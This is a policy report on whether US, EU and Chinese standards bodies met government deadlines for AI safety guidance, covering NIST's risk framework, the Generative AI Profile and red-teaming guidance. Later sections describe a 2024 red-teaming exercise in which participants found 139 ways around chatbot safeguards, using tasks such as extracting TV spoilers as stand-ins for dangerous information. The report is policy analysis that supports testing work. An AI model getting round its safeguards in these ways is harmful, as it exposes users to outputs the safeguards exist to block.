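# How well standards bodies have met government deadlines for AI safety guidance

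## How governments hand technical AI guidance to standards bodies

Governments often set artificial intelligence policy in general terms and leave the technical details to a technical agency or a standards body (an organisation that writes specifications for industry). For example, a law or presidential order may require companies to test powerful AI models without describing the tests, which the agency or standards body specifies later. This work often has a due date, called a delegated deadline. The United States, the European Union and China have all delegated work in this way, on subjects including red-teaming, in which testers try to make an AI system fail or cause harm, and the labelling of AI-generated pictures.

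Governments delegate technical guidance partly because few legislators or White House lawyers can design a test for a language model. Another reason is that numbers go out of date. President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) called for reports from companies building very large models. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations, meaning the individual arithmetical steps of training, and at 10^23 for models that learn mainly from biological sequence data. These figures applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions, which the Secretary was then to update regularly. A third reason, which official texts seldom give, is probably political, in that people who agree that models should be safe may not agree on a number.

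This practice has continued through changes of government. President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary government testing for models with strong hacking abilities, which it called "covered frontier models". The order did not define the term, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out, but gave agencies 60 days to do so.

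When a government delegates technical guidance to a standards body, companies know what the government wants, but until the guidance is published they don't know how to show that they have done it. A deadline is meant to keep this wait short, but it has little force of its own in an executive order. These orders ordinarily end with a clause saying that they create no right a private party could enforce in court, so a developer waiting for late guidance cannot sue under the order.

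### Three forms of delegation

The United States usually assigns technical AI guidance by instructing a government agency. Most of these assignments have gone to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes mostly voluntary technical guidance. As of March 2026, NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* listed two Acts of Congress, four executive orders and the AI Action Plan of July 2025 as sources of the agency's instructions. Because such an agency is part of the government, the President can give it a deadline in days, and the next President can cancel the work.

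Europe relies on private organisations for technical AI guidance. The European Commission, the EU's executive, sends a formal request to CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, whose members come from industry, academia and civil society, writes the text. Commission officials attend meetings but, according to the Commission, do not draft. For the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, the request covers ten areas, from risk management to conformity assessment. Although the request can include a deadline, the Commission cannot force the committee's outside experts to agree by then.

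China pairs a regulator with a national standards committee. For AI-generated content, these are the Cyberspace Administration of China, a ministry-level agency, and TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The regulator sets the requirement, and the committee writes the standard that explains how to meet it. Both work within the state, which makes it easier to bring the requirement and the standard into force together. Chinese law allows national standards to be either mandatory or recommended, so the committee's standard can itself be compulsory.

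### Guidance, standards and binding rules

The documents that come out of these processes differ in legal force, and people often call all of them "standards".

Guidance is advice, such as NIST's 2024 draft on the misuse of powerful models. NIST described the draft as "voluntary best practices", and a developer could have ignored it without breaking the law. A voluntary standard differs in that it comes from a formal consensus process, and its requirements are usually written so that an auditor can check them. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how an organisation should manage its AI work. A customer can require it in a contract, but a regulator may not accept it. The European Commission found that the standard's aims and definitions did not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and asked for a new European standard instead.

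A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested, reviewed and cited in the EU's Official Journal. Following it is voluntary, but a company that does so gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume its product meets the matching legal requirements unless they can prove otherwise. A company that doesn't follow the standard has to show that its product meets those requirements. The EU's codes of practice, which companies can sign to show how they meet certain duties under the AI Act, do not carry this presumption.

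A binding rule leaves no such choice. Laws and regulations are binding, and so is a Chinese mandatory standard.

Documents can move between these categories because a binding text can refer to a voluntary one, as the 2023 order did in two places. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from developers of dual-use foundation models, its term for large general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public health. Those reports had to include results from red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST". Until NIST produced the guidance, companies were to report whatever testing they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order also told the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate NIST's general framework for AI risk into guidelines for critical infrastructure,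 and told other officials to then take steps towards making those guidelines mandatory. A late or vague NIST document could therefore weaken a legal duty, even though the document was voluntary.

### The 2023 order and the changes of name

Executive Order 14110 dealt with immigration, patents, civil rights, workers and the government's own use of AI, as well as safety testing, and set deadlines for dozens of tasks. Section 4.1, the most important part for standards, gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines on generative AI (systems that create text, images and other content), secure software development and red-teaming. Section 4.5 dealt with labelling and detecting AI-generated content.

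The order lasted less than fifteen months. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked it on 20 January 2025, Trump's first day back in office, along with 77 other executive actions. The revocation ended the unfinished assignments but did not automatically withdraw what agencies had already published. The new order directed two White House officials to review past actions and to rescind, replace or amend them "as appropriate". A further order three days later called for a review specifically of actions taken under Order 14110. The status of each NIST document therefore has to be checked separately.

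The office that wrote several of these documents was called the US AI Safety Institute under Biden, when it was part of NIST, and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented this as a break with the past, after which innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The new centre's list of tasks was less of a break, and included guidelines, help with voluntary standards, agreements with developers, and testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

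By autumn 2026 the same office's web page called it NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* and listed almost the same tasks. This second renaming followed The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI".

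The order's definition of the new term, quoted in Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), borrows the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. A federal document about "SI" is therefore about ordinary AI systems, and not only the hypothetical machines, far beyond human ability, that researchers usually mean by superintelligence. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that agencies don't have to rewrite older documents, so both terms will stay in use. NIST's news page lists a draft called *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* above assessments that still carry the name CAISI. ("Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from an AI system, usually to do something harmful.) The institute's consortium of outside partners also changed its name in May 2026, from the AI Safety Institute Consortium to the NIST AI Consortium.

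### Was the work on time?

Assessing a standards body's timeliness takes four pieces of information: the deadline the government set, the date of the first draft, the date of the final text, and the document's current status. A body can publish a draft on time but never finish it, or finish on time and have the document withdrawn a year later.

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Section 4.1 allowed 270 days for the work, so it was due on Friday 26 July 2024.

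NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* describes five products the agency released that day. Three were final versions of drafts published on 29 April, and one was testing software. The fifth, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, was an initial public draft, a first version released for comment and not yet the agency's settled advice. Comments were open until 9 September, 45 days after the deadline.

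Whether that draft met the deadline depends on which wording in the order is applied. Section 4.1 told NIST to "establish appropriate guidelines" that would enable developers to carry out red-teaming. It then said that these efforts should include "coordinating or developing guidelines" on assessing and managing the safety of dual-use foundation models. NIST met the deadline under the second wording, because publishing a draft is part of developing guidelines. It is hard to say that NIST had established guidelines while it was still asking the public what they should contain, so under the first wording the draft missed the deadline. Elsewhere, the same section asked only for "launching an initiative" to create guidance and benchmarks, which an agency could do without producing a document.

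The government counted the publication of a draft as meeting the deadline. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) reported that agencies had completed every 270-day action "on schedule", and the first safety item on its list was the misuse draft, "released for public comment". Axios' *Biden administration hits AI executive order deadlines* (2024) also listed the draft among the completed milestones. Neither account is false, but a reader could easily have concluded that the guidance was finished. It is better to record the draft as on time and date the final text separately, because the gap between them can be long. NIST's three finished documents took 88 days to go from draft to final, and at that pace a draft first published on the due date would not have become final until late October.

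Some deadlines run from an event other than the signing and are easy to miscalculate. Homeland Security had 180 days, until 27 April 2024, to complete its guidelines for critical infrastructure. The step towards making them mandatory was due within 240 days of their completion. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Timeline* of the order gives 26 June 2024 for that step, which is 240 days after Biden's signature. Counting from 27 April gives 23 December 2024, about six months later. If the first agency finishes its task late, the second agency's deadline also moves later, so the delay does not mean the second agency has missed its deadline.

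The order's revocation also complicates the score. Its 540-day limit for setting up new AI research institutes would have expired on 22 April 2025, three months after the order was revoked. It would be unfair to count a deadline that lapsed this way as missed.

### Was it technically specific?

A document can meet its deadline and still lack technical depth, which requires specific measurements, thresholds and procedures rather than only aims. Order 14110 contains both kinds of language. Its definition of a dual-use foundation model relies on "high levels of performance" at tasks that pose a serious risk, and engineers could disagree about what counts as high. The reporting threshold of 10^26 operations is easier to apply because a developer can estimate how many operations a model's training uses and compare that number with the threshold.

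Much guidance falls between general advice and a fully specified procedure. In one of its final documents from July 2024, NIST suggests analysing training data for signs of poisoning, in which someone plants malicious examples to corrupt a model. This is more useful than telling developers to keep their data safe, because it gives them something to look for. A fully specified procedure would also set out how to look, how much of the data to examine and what result should stop the training. The number of recommendations is a poor measure of how useful guidance is, since one well-described test can help an engineer more than two hundred general suggestions.

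What a threshold measures matters as much as whether one exists, because a precise threshold can still measure the wrong thing. The amount of computing used to train a model is easy to count, but it is only a proxy for what the model can do, and a small model may be dangerous in one narrow field. The order tried to address this by setting a much lower threshold for biological models.

### Did developers use it?

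Uptake means that developers changed what they do because of a document. Direct evidence of this is rare, so it helps to rank the available evidence.

Citation is the weakest kind of evidence that guidance is being used. A company may mention a NIST document in a policy paper, or a government may praise its own work, without anyone testing models differently. In a 2024 fact sheet, the White House called NIST's framework for AI risk "widely adopted both in the U.S. and globally" but did not name an adopter or explain what adoption involved.

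A signature is stronger because outsiders can check whether the company keeps its promise. The same fact sheet announced that Apple had signed the voluntary AI commitments that 15 other companies had already made to the White House. But a company can sign commitments that require nothing beyond what it already does.

The best evidence that a company has adopted a guideline is a documented change in practice, such as a new test, a delayed release, or a label added to a product. Even then, the cause may be uncertain. Standards bodies consult the leading developers and often write down what those developers already do, so a company's methods may match a guideline because the guideline was based on them. The case for adoption is fairly good if the practice appeared only after the guideline did and the company gives the guideline as its reason. If a binding rule appeared at the same time, the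 rule may explain most of the change.

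## The AI Risk Management Framework ordered by Congress

Congress gave NIST an AI deadline almost three years before Executive Order 14110. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence act, called for a voluntary framework that organisations could use to manage the risks of AI systems. NIST consulted widely and finished the resulting AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) nearly on time. Large companies praised it, and this success set expectations for the assignments that followed.

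### Twenty-five days late

Title 15 of the U.S. Code gave NIST's director two years from 1 January 2021 to "work to develop, and periodically update" the framework in collaboration with other public and private organisations. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, 25 days after the deadline.

It is fairer to record the framework as slightly late, because a deadline that an agency can meet without finishing the work doesn't limit much. On a literal reading, though, NIST was not late. Congress wrote "shall work to develop", not "shall publish", and by the due date the agency had been working on the framework in public for seventeen months.

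NIST spent most of the two years asking people what the framework should contain. It published a request for information on 29 July 2021, nearly seven months after the Act became law, and then extended the deadline for replies from 19 August to 15 September (NIST, 2021). It held its first workshop on 19–21 October and released a concept paper on 13 December (NIST, *AI RMF Development*, 2021).

NIST published the first full draft on 17 March 2022, according to *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), a note on the law firm Wiley's website. NIST held a second workshop at the end of that month and took comments until 29 April. It published the second draft, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), on 18 August, along with an early version of the Playbook, an online companion that suggests actions for each part of the framework. FedScoop's *NIST releases expanded artificial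 intelligence risk management framework draft* (2022) reported that this version of the Playbook covered only half of the framework. Comments closed on 29 September, and NIST held a third workshop on 18–19 October. It released a complete Playbook on 30 March 2023, two months after version 1.0 of the framework.

This consultation took longer than later deadlines allowed. In 2021, NIST gave respondents 27 extra days to reply, slightly more than the final delay, although that may be a coincidence. Version 1.0 appeared 315 days after the first draft, while the three documents that NIST finished in July 2024 took 88 days from draft to final version. A 270-day limit like the one in Executive Order 14110 would have expired in late September 2021, before NIST held its first workshop.

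### Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, security, privacy and fairness. NIST warns that these can conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a model less accurate when there is little data. NIST leaves each organisation to settle such conflicts.

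Most of the practical content sits in four "functions", which are groups of related tasks.

The Govern function applies to the whole organisation. A company decides who is responsible for AI risk, trains its staff, keeps an inventory of its AI systems and plans how to retire them safely. NIST expects this work to support the rest of the framework.

In the Map function, the company writes down what a particular system is for, who will use it, whom it could harm and what the limits of its knowledge are. The company should then know enough to make a first decision about whether to build or deploy the system.

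Measure covers testing. The company chooses metrics for the risks, starting with the most significant, and tests the system before deployment and regularly afterwards. It also documents any risks it can't measure.

In the Manage function, the company acts on the results by ranking the risks and deciding whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one. It also prepares for incidents and makes someone responsible for switching off a system that behaves in ways its makers did not intend.

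The functions divide into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a desired outcome in a sentence or two, such as "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." Organisations can pick the ones that suit them, and NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that the actions "do not constitute a checklist".

### Measure 2.6, worked through

The framework leaves much to its user, as in Measure 2.6, the subcategory on safety. Measure 2.6 calls for organisations to evaluate a system's safety risks regularly. Before deployment, the organisation should demonstrate that the system is safe, that the remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance", and that the system can fail safely. The safety metrics should cover reliability, robustness, real-time monitoring and how quickly people respond to failures.

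Suppose a hospital wants to deploy a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines. In testing, it recommends a dangerous dose in one of every 2,000 conversations. To apply Measure 2.6, the hospital has to compare this result with its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is prepared to bear. NIST's framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and where no law or professional guideline sets one, the organisation should define a reasonable level itself. Two hospitals could therefore follow the framework and reach different decisions. One that tolerates a dangerous answer in 1,000 conversations could deploy the chatbot, but one that tolerates only one in 10,000 could not.

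The hospital also has to decide how often to repeat the test, how many conversations to sample and what counts as a dangerous dose. The Playbook doesn't give a sample size or a pass mark, but its suggestions for this subcategory help a little. NIST suggests testing the system under heavy load, recreating the conditions of past accidents and near misses, and collecting statistics on injuries, downtime and response times. It also suggests comparing the results with the organisation's risk tolerance, a number the hospital chose itself.

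An auditor could check that the hospital had set a tolerance, run tests and compared the results with it, but could not use the framework to show that the tolerance was too high. NIST comes closest to setting a fixed limit elsewhere in the document, where it says that development and deployment should stop when a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels". It gives examples, such as severe harms that are already occurring or catastrophic risks, but no measure of either.

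### Is the framework too general?

An obvious objection is that an organisation is unlikely to fail a test if it sets the pass mark itself. NIST partly conceded this in version 1.0 of the framework, which describes a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". An accompanying roadmap lists benchmarks, testbeds and standardised evaluation methods as work still to do. NIST also put off evaluating whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy, saying it would do so in future.

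NIST's reply is that it wrote the framework for every sector. The aims listed in an appendix include making the framework "universally applicable to any AI technology" and avoiding "one-size-fits-all requirements". No single limit on error rates would suit both a bank that screens loan applications and a factory that runs robots. More specific advice was to come in "profiles", which apply the framework to a particular use or sector, such as hiring.

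This is a good reason to leave out thresholds, but a weaker reason to leave out methods. NIST could have explained how to choose a sample or report uncertainty without deciding how much risk a hospital should accept. Version 1.0 rarely explains how to measure the many things it lists for measurement, although Congress had asked for a framework that would "identify and provide standards, guidelines, best practices, methodologies", and NIST's own aims included offering metrics.

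The profiles have also come slowly. NIST published one for generative AI in July 2024. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists only a concept note for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. NIST released that note on 7 April 2026, more than three years after version 1.0 of the framework.

AI systems changed a good deal in that time. In the slide presentation *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (2026), Schlenoff, the head of NIST's AI standards division, called governance approaches designed for predictive AI "brittle" when applied to agents, which plan and carry out tasks on their own. Schlenoff did not single out the framework, but NIST wrote it before such agents were in wide use.

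### Who uses it

Much of the public evidence of uptake is praise. Schlenoff's slides quote seven companies and trade associations that wrote to the White House in 2025 in support of NIST's AI work. IBM saw the framework as a way to align allies' AI policies with those of the United States. PepsiCo called it a "critical tool" for promoting flexible policies, and Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment, valued the common vocabulary it gives developers and their customers. None of the quotations describes a test a company added or a product it held back. The Software and Information Industry Association came closest, crediting NIST's leadership with improving the quality of American models, but the quotation gives no example.

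Microsoft has gone somewhat further. Its 2024 transparency report on responsible AI described the company's work under the framework's headings of govern, map, measure and manage, which is better evidence of the framework's influence than praise. However, Microsoft had published an internal standard for responsible AI in 2022, before NIST finished version 1.0, so the headings may partly describe work the company was already doing.

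State law can give companies a stronger reason to use the framework. Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. It offered a defence to a company that found and corrected its own violation, if the company otherwise complied with the latest version of NIST's framework or a recognised equivalent.

No company could use this defence, because Colorado repealed the Act on 14 May 2026, before its main duties had begun, and replaced it with SB 26-189 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). Companies must comply with the new law from 1 January 2027.

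Colorado's attorney general is still writing the rules for SB 26-189, and businesses want more certainty about enforcement. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that such a statement does not bind the office later. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations or, failing that, a formal chance to correct violations. Enforcement is on hold after the AI company xAI challenged the earlier Act in court in April 2026, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

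The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has a similar defence. A company can avoid liability for a violation that it discovers through an internal review if it "substantially complies" with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. NIST could therefore change what qualifies for the defence by updating the profile, without a vote by the Texas legislature.

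The framework's generality creates a legal problem under these laws, because a court may have to decide what it means to comply substantially with suggestions that NIST tells organisations to pick from as they like. A company with thorough paperwork could probably make a respectable case even if its tests were poor. The defence encourages companies to adopt the framework, but it isn't evidence that they have done so.

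### The revision ordered in July 2025

NIST planned from the start to update the framework, and in version 1.0 it promised a formal review by 2028. The Trump administration asked for changes sooner. Its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 called for a revision "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", as quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America's AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025). The plan set no deadline for the revision.

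The framework contains less to remove than this instruction suggests. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis from a Georgetown University research centre, noted that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. Nor does the framework use the phrase "climate change", although Measure 2.12 covers the environmental impact of training and running models. Diversity does appear in the category Govern 3, which prioritises "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes", and in an appendix that lists experts in that field among the people who help design AI systems.

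An editor could delete the listed words in an afternoon. Deciding what to do with related passages that don't use those words is harder. These include the subcategory on evaluating fairness and bias, and the advice that people from different backgrounds should help assess a system. Under NIST's numbering scheme, a light edit would produce version 1.1 and a major rewrite version 2.0.

No draft of either kind appears to have come out by December 2026. In August 2026, NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the online copy of the framework's opening pages, carried a notice that "A revised version is in progress." In mid-November, the page of the NIST programme responsible for the framework still listed no revised draft, although it did list a recent call for comments on a separate document on evaluating AI systems.

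By then 484 days had passed since the Action Plan, whereas NIST had produced the first draft of the whole framework 440 days after the 2021 Act. The Action Plan's lack of a deadline may explain part of the difference, and NIST may also be attempting a broader update than the plan required, but it has not given a reason in its notices. NIST still offers version 1.0 for download with Govern 3 intact, and has said it will update the Playbook only after revising the framework.

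## Red-teaming and evaluation guidance under the 2023 US executive order

Executive Order 14110 gave NIST a harder assignment than the risk framework and much less time. Congress had allowed two years for the framework, a single general document, whereas Section 4.1(a) of the order allowed 270 days, until 26 July 2024, for guidance on several technical subjects. NIST finished the two documents that extended its earlier work, but it appears never to have published a separate procedure for red-teaming.

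### Five tasks and what NIST released

Section 4.1(a), as printed in the Federal Register, contains two main instructions. The first was to write guidelines for developing and deploying safe AI systems. These had to include a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI and a companion to NIST's existing advice on secure software. NIST also had to start an initiative on guidance and benchmarks for testing what AI systems can do, especially where those abilities could cause harm. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring method, for comparing AI systems.)

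The second instruction required NIST to establish guidelines that would enable developers to red-team their models, and to help make testing environments available. The order's definition of red-teaming covered discriminatory output and unforeseen behaviour as well as deliberate misuse.

Some outside experts expected a demanding document. When NIST asked the public for advice, IAPS, a policy institute, proposed specific guidelines and practices in its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (2024). Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) describes NIST's job as producing "rigorous standards for extensive red-team testing", though Section 4.1(a) of the order uses the softer word "appropriate".

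The table sets each task beside what NIST had released by the deadline.

| Task in section 4.1(a) | NIST's response by 26 July 2024 | State on that day |
|---|---|---|
| Companion to the AI RMF for generative AI | Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) | Final |
| Companion to the Secure Software Development Framework | Secure development profile (SP 800-218A) | Final |
| Initiative on evaluation guidance and benchmarks | ARIA testing programme and the NIST GenAI challenge | Under way |
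| Guidelines and procedures for red-teaming | Draft on misuse risk (NIST AI 800-1) | First draft, on a wider subject |
| Testing environments | Dioptra software | Released |

The evaluation task required only an initiative, and NIST had announced two: the GenAI challenge on 29 April and Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) on 28 May.

### The Generative AI Profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile after its subtitle, is the companion to the risk framework. NIST wrote it with a public working group, which concentrated on governance, testing before release, the origin of content and the disclosure of incidents. Most of the profile's suggested actions concern those four subjects.

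The Profile covers 12 risks. Five arise when a system malfunctions: confident false statements (which NIST calls "confabulation"), dangerous recommendations, leaks of personal data, bias, and faults in components from other suppliers. Another five involve how people use a system: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with hacking, disinformation, abusive sexual imagery, and users' excessive trust in or attachment to a chatbot. The remaining two are environmental damage and intellectual property infringement.

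NIST suggests just over 200 actions for these risks, sorted under the framework's functions of govern, map, measure and manage. Each action has a code and a list of the risks it addresses. For instance, MS-2.8-002, under the measure function, is to document the instructions that red-teamers receive.

Parts of the Profile are more specific than the framework it accompanies. NIST names existing bias tests that developers could run, including Winogender Schemas, a set of paired sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. For tools that identify AI-made content, it suggests measuring false positive and false negative rates. The advice on the most serious risks is less specific. For example, NIST asks developers to verify that their systems "properly handle" queries that could lead to cyber-attacks or weapons, but doesn't define proper handling.

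NIST attributed this to the "generally immature state" of the science of measuring AI. It also limited the Profile to risks for which there was evidence, leaving out speculative risks that more advanced systems might pose. On biological weapons, it cited studies in which language models gave little help beyond what a search engine offered, and noted that this finding applied to the models of the time. This was a defensible reading of the evidence in July 2024, but as a result the Profile gave the least detail on the dangerous capabilities that the order had singled out.

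### What one red-teaming action leaves open

Red-teaming appears in several of the Profile's actions. MP-5.1-005 suggests "adversarial role-playing exercises, GAI red-teaming, or chaos testing" to find unexpected ways in which a system could fail. ("GAI" is NIST's abbreviation for generative AI, and chaos testing means deliberately disrupting parts of a system to see how it copes.)

Suppose a small company wants to carry out this action before releasing a chatbot that helps pupils with their homework. NIST joins the three exercises with "or", so the company first has to choose one. If it chooses red-teaming, an appendix describes four kinds of team: members of the public, specialists, a combination of both, and people working with an AI system. NIST advises that public exercises can be more effective with large groups, but does not say how large. Under another action, the company should check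 that the testers were not directly involved in developing the same model, which excludes the engineers who know it best.

The company must then decide how long to test and whether to test the model alone or the finished product with its filters. It must also define failure. Encouraging self-harm is clearly a serious failure and a mistake in algebra probably isn't, but writing a pupil's whole essay could be classed as serious or not.

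The hardest decision is which result should stop the release. Suppose 20 testers hold 50 conversations each, and none of the 1,000 contains a serious failure. If these were a random sample of ordinary use, the company could be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate was below about 3 in 1,000. (When a test finds no failures, three divided by the number of trials closely approximates this limit.) At that rate, a service that handles 100,000 conversations a day could still produce up to 300 serious failures daily.

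Even that conclusion would be too strong, because red-teamers try to cause failures and their conversations are not a random sample. Red-teaming can show that a failure is possible, but the company needs other evidence to estimate how often pupils would encounter it. NIST recommends field testing with large groups of users to estimate how likely a harm is.

One company could complete MP-5.1-005 in an afternoon with five volunteers, and another could spend three weeks on it with child-safety specialists. An auditor could not tell from the action's wording which effort was adequate. The order called for procedures, but this action leaves each developer to write its own.

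### Secure development and the Dioptra software

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya et al., 2024) adapted NIST's existing general guide to writing secure software, the Secure Software Development Framework, for organisations that build AI models, build products on those models, or buy those products. Booth and colleagues published the draft on 29 April 2024 and took comments until 2 June, which left them less than eight weeks to revise it into a final text.

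The additions mostly extend familiar security practices to parts of an AI system that ordinary software lacks. For example, a company that restricts access to its source code should protect its model weights the same way. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The company should also protect reward models, which score a model's answers during training.

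Booth and colleagues acknowledge that some established practices don't transfer well to AI models. Developers can track every change to a program's code, but a model's final weights exist only after training, and the developer may not be able to trace everything that shaped them. They advise applying the practices as far as possible and documenting whatever the practices don't cover.

This profile, too, is "not a checklist to follow". It covers only cybersecurity, and only the period before a system goes into operation. Contracts offer a plausible route to adoption, because a buyer can use one to specify which company is responsible for each practice and how that company will show that it has complied. The profile builds on version 1.1 of the underlying framework, and NIST has since drafted version 1.2.

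Dioptra, the testing software, is NIST's response to the order's request for test environments. It is free and open-source, and NIST intended it partly for government agencies and smaller businesses that want to check a developer's claims. A user chooses a type of attack, applies it to a model and measures how much worse the model performs. For example, if a model correctly identifies 95 per cent of road signs normally but only 60 per cent under attack, the attack has reduced its accuracy by 35 percentage points.

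That kind of measurement works best when every question has a right answer, as with road signs. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, because someone must first decide whether each reply is harmful. The Generative AI Profile recommends a test environment "such as NIST Dioptra" for seven of its 12 risks, including weapons information and hateful content, but someone must still make that judgement when using the software. Dioptra is the most concrete product NIST released for section 4.1(a), because developers can download and run it, but they still need a procedure that specifies which tests to run and what results are acceptable.

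### The missing procedure

NIST tracked its progress on these tasks on a web page whose title includes the words "Develop guidelines for AI red teaming". On that page it listed the misuse-risk draft, Dioptra, ARIA and the GenAI challenge, none of which is a red-teaming procedure. NIST also wrote on the page, which it updated after the deadline had arrived, that it "is developing guidelines for AI evaluation and red-teaming".

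NIST's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) covers how a company should manage the risk of deliberate misuse. The order's definition of red-teaming also covered accidental harms and discrimination. NIST could still argue that the draft was the guideline, because a note to it quotes from the order's red-teaming instruction, including the part about assessing and managing the safety of these models, and the draft does respond to that part.

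Little had changed by the end of Biden's term. In mid-January 2025 the AI Safety Institute was seeking comments on a second draft of the misuse document, according to its web page, NIST's *Guidelines* (2024). Trump revoked the order three days after the page was last updated, so NIST no longer had a presidential instruction to finish the red-teaming task.

The gap also affected the order's reporting rule. Under a temporary arrangement, developers reported whatever red-team tests they had run on certain dangers, and this arrangement seems to have lasted as long as the order did. The government could therefore learn what each company had tested, but had no common method for comparing the results.

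### The exercise of October 2024

NIST was nevertheless involved in red-teaming. Its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) includes red-teaming as one of three levels of testing, meant to identify possible harms and stress-test a model's safeguards. The other two are model testing, which uses prepared prompts, and field testing, in which people use a system as they normally would.

The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran the red-teaming in partnership with the ARIA pilot. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025) describes an online stage in September and October 2024, open to US residents aged 18 or over. The 457 people who enrolled tried to make three language models break their rules in three everyday tasks: planning meals, giving travel advice, and discussing television without revealing the plot.

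An in-person exercise followed at the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS) in Arlington, Virginia, on 24–26 October. The organisers chose the red-teamers from the 30 highest scorers online and divided them into two teams. Four companies volunteered products for testing. The teams looked for failures in six categories of risk and then assessed how useful the categories were. One of the exercise's two stated aims was to test the Generative AI Profile, which NIST had published three months earlier, as a framework for red-teaming.

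Kennedy and colleagues attribute the in-person event to Humane Intelligence and an "undisclosed U.S. government partner". Other accounts connect it with NIST. One participant's blog post from the time, *Red Teaming*, describes the conference event as the second phase of the NIST-ARIA exercise.

Wired first reported what happened next in August 2025. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises Wired's report, gives a figure of around 40 participants. This is more than the 30 top scorers, but Wired's figure may include other participants. The products came from Meta, Anote, Synthesia and Robust Intelligence, which is now part of Cisco. Participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards.

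That total is hard to interpret without the full report, because it depends on how the teams distinguished between methods and doesn't show how serious each was. The finding about the Profile matters more here. According to The Decoder, participants found some of NIST's risk categories too vaguely defined to be useful in practice.

The organisers were already sympathetic to this criticism. Kennedy and colleagues write that the exercise responded to a concern that popular lists of risks are too general for most red-teaming, since norms differ between settings. Participants may also have been more likely to notice vagueness because the organisers had asked them to judge the categories. But the critics included Reva Schwartz, a co-author of the paper, whom NIST thanks in the Profile among its staff and guest researchers.

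The participants wrote a report on the exercise, but it never came out. The same participant confirmed this in a later post, *unofficial publication* (2025), noting that "it was January 2025" and leaving readers to draw their own conclusions. Several people familiar with the matter told Wired that officials had held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

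Political caution is therefore the best-supported explanation, but the public evidence for it comes mainly from unnamed people and doesn't show who made the decision. If officials acted before 20 January 2025, they were anticipating the new administration's wishes, not following its orders. One anonymous participant suspected that hostility to work on diversity was a factor. The report also dealt with weaknesses in four identifiable companies' products, which may have contributed.

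NIST did publish results from the wider ARIA pilot in November 2025, under the Trump administration. The report (NIST, 2025) covers the three mundane settings and identifies the tested applications only by letter. It includes the instructions given to red-teamers and is probably the closest NIST has come to publishing a red-teaming procedure. The settings were harmless substitutes for more serious ones. For example, getting a chatbot to reveal the end of a television series stood in for extracting private or dangerous information.

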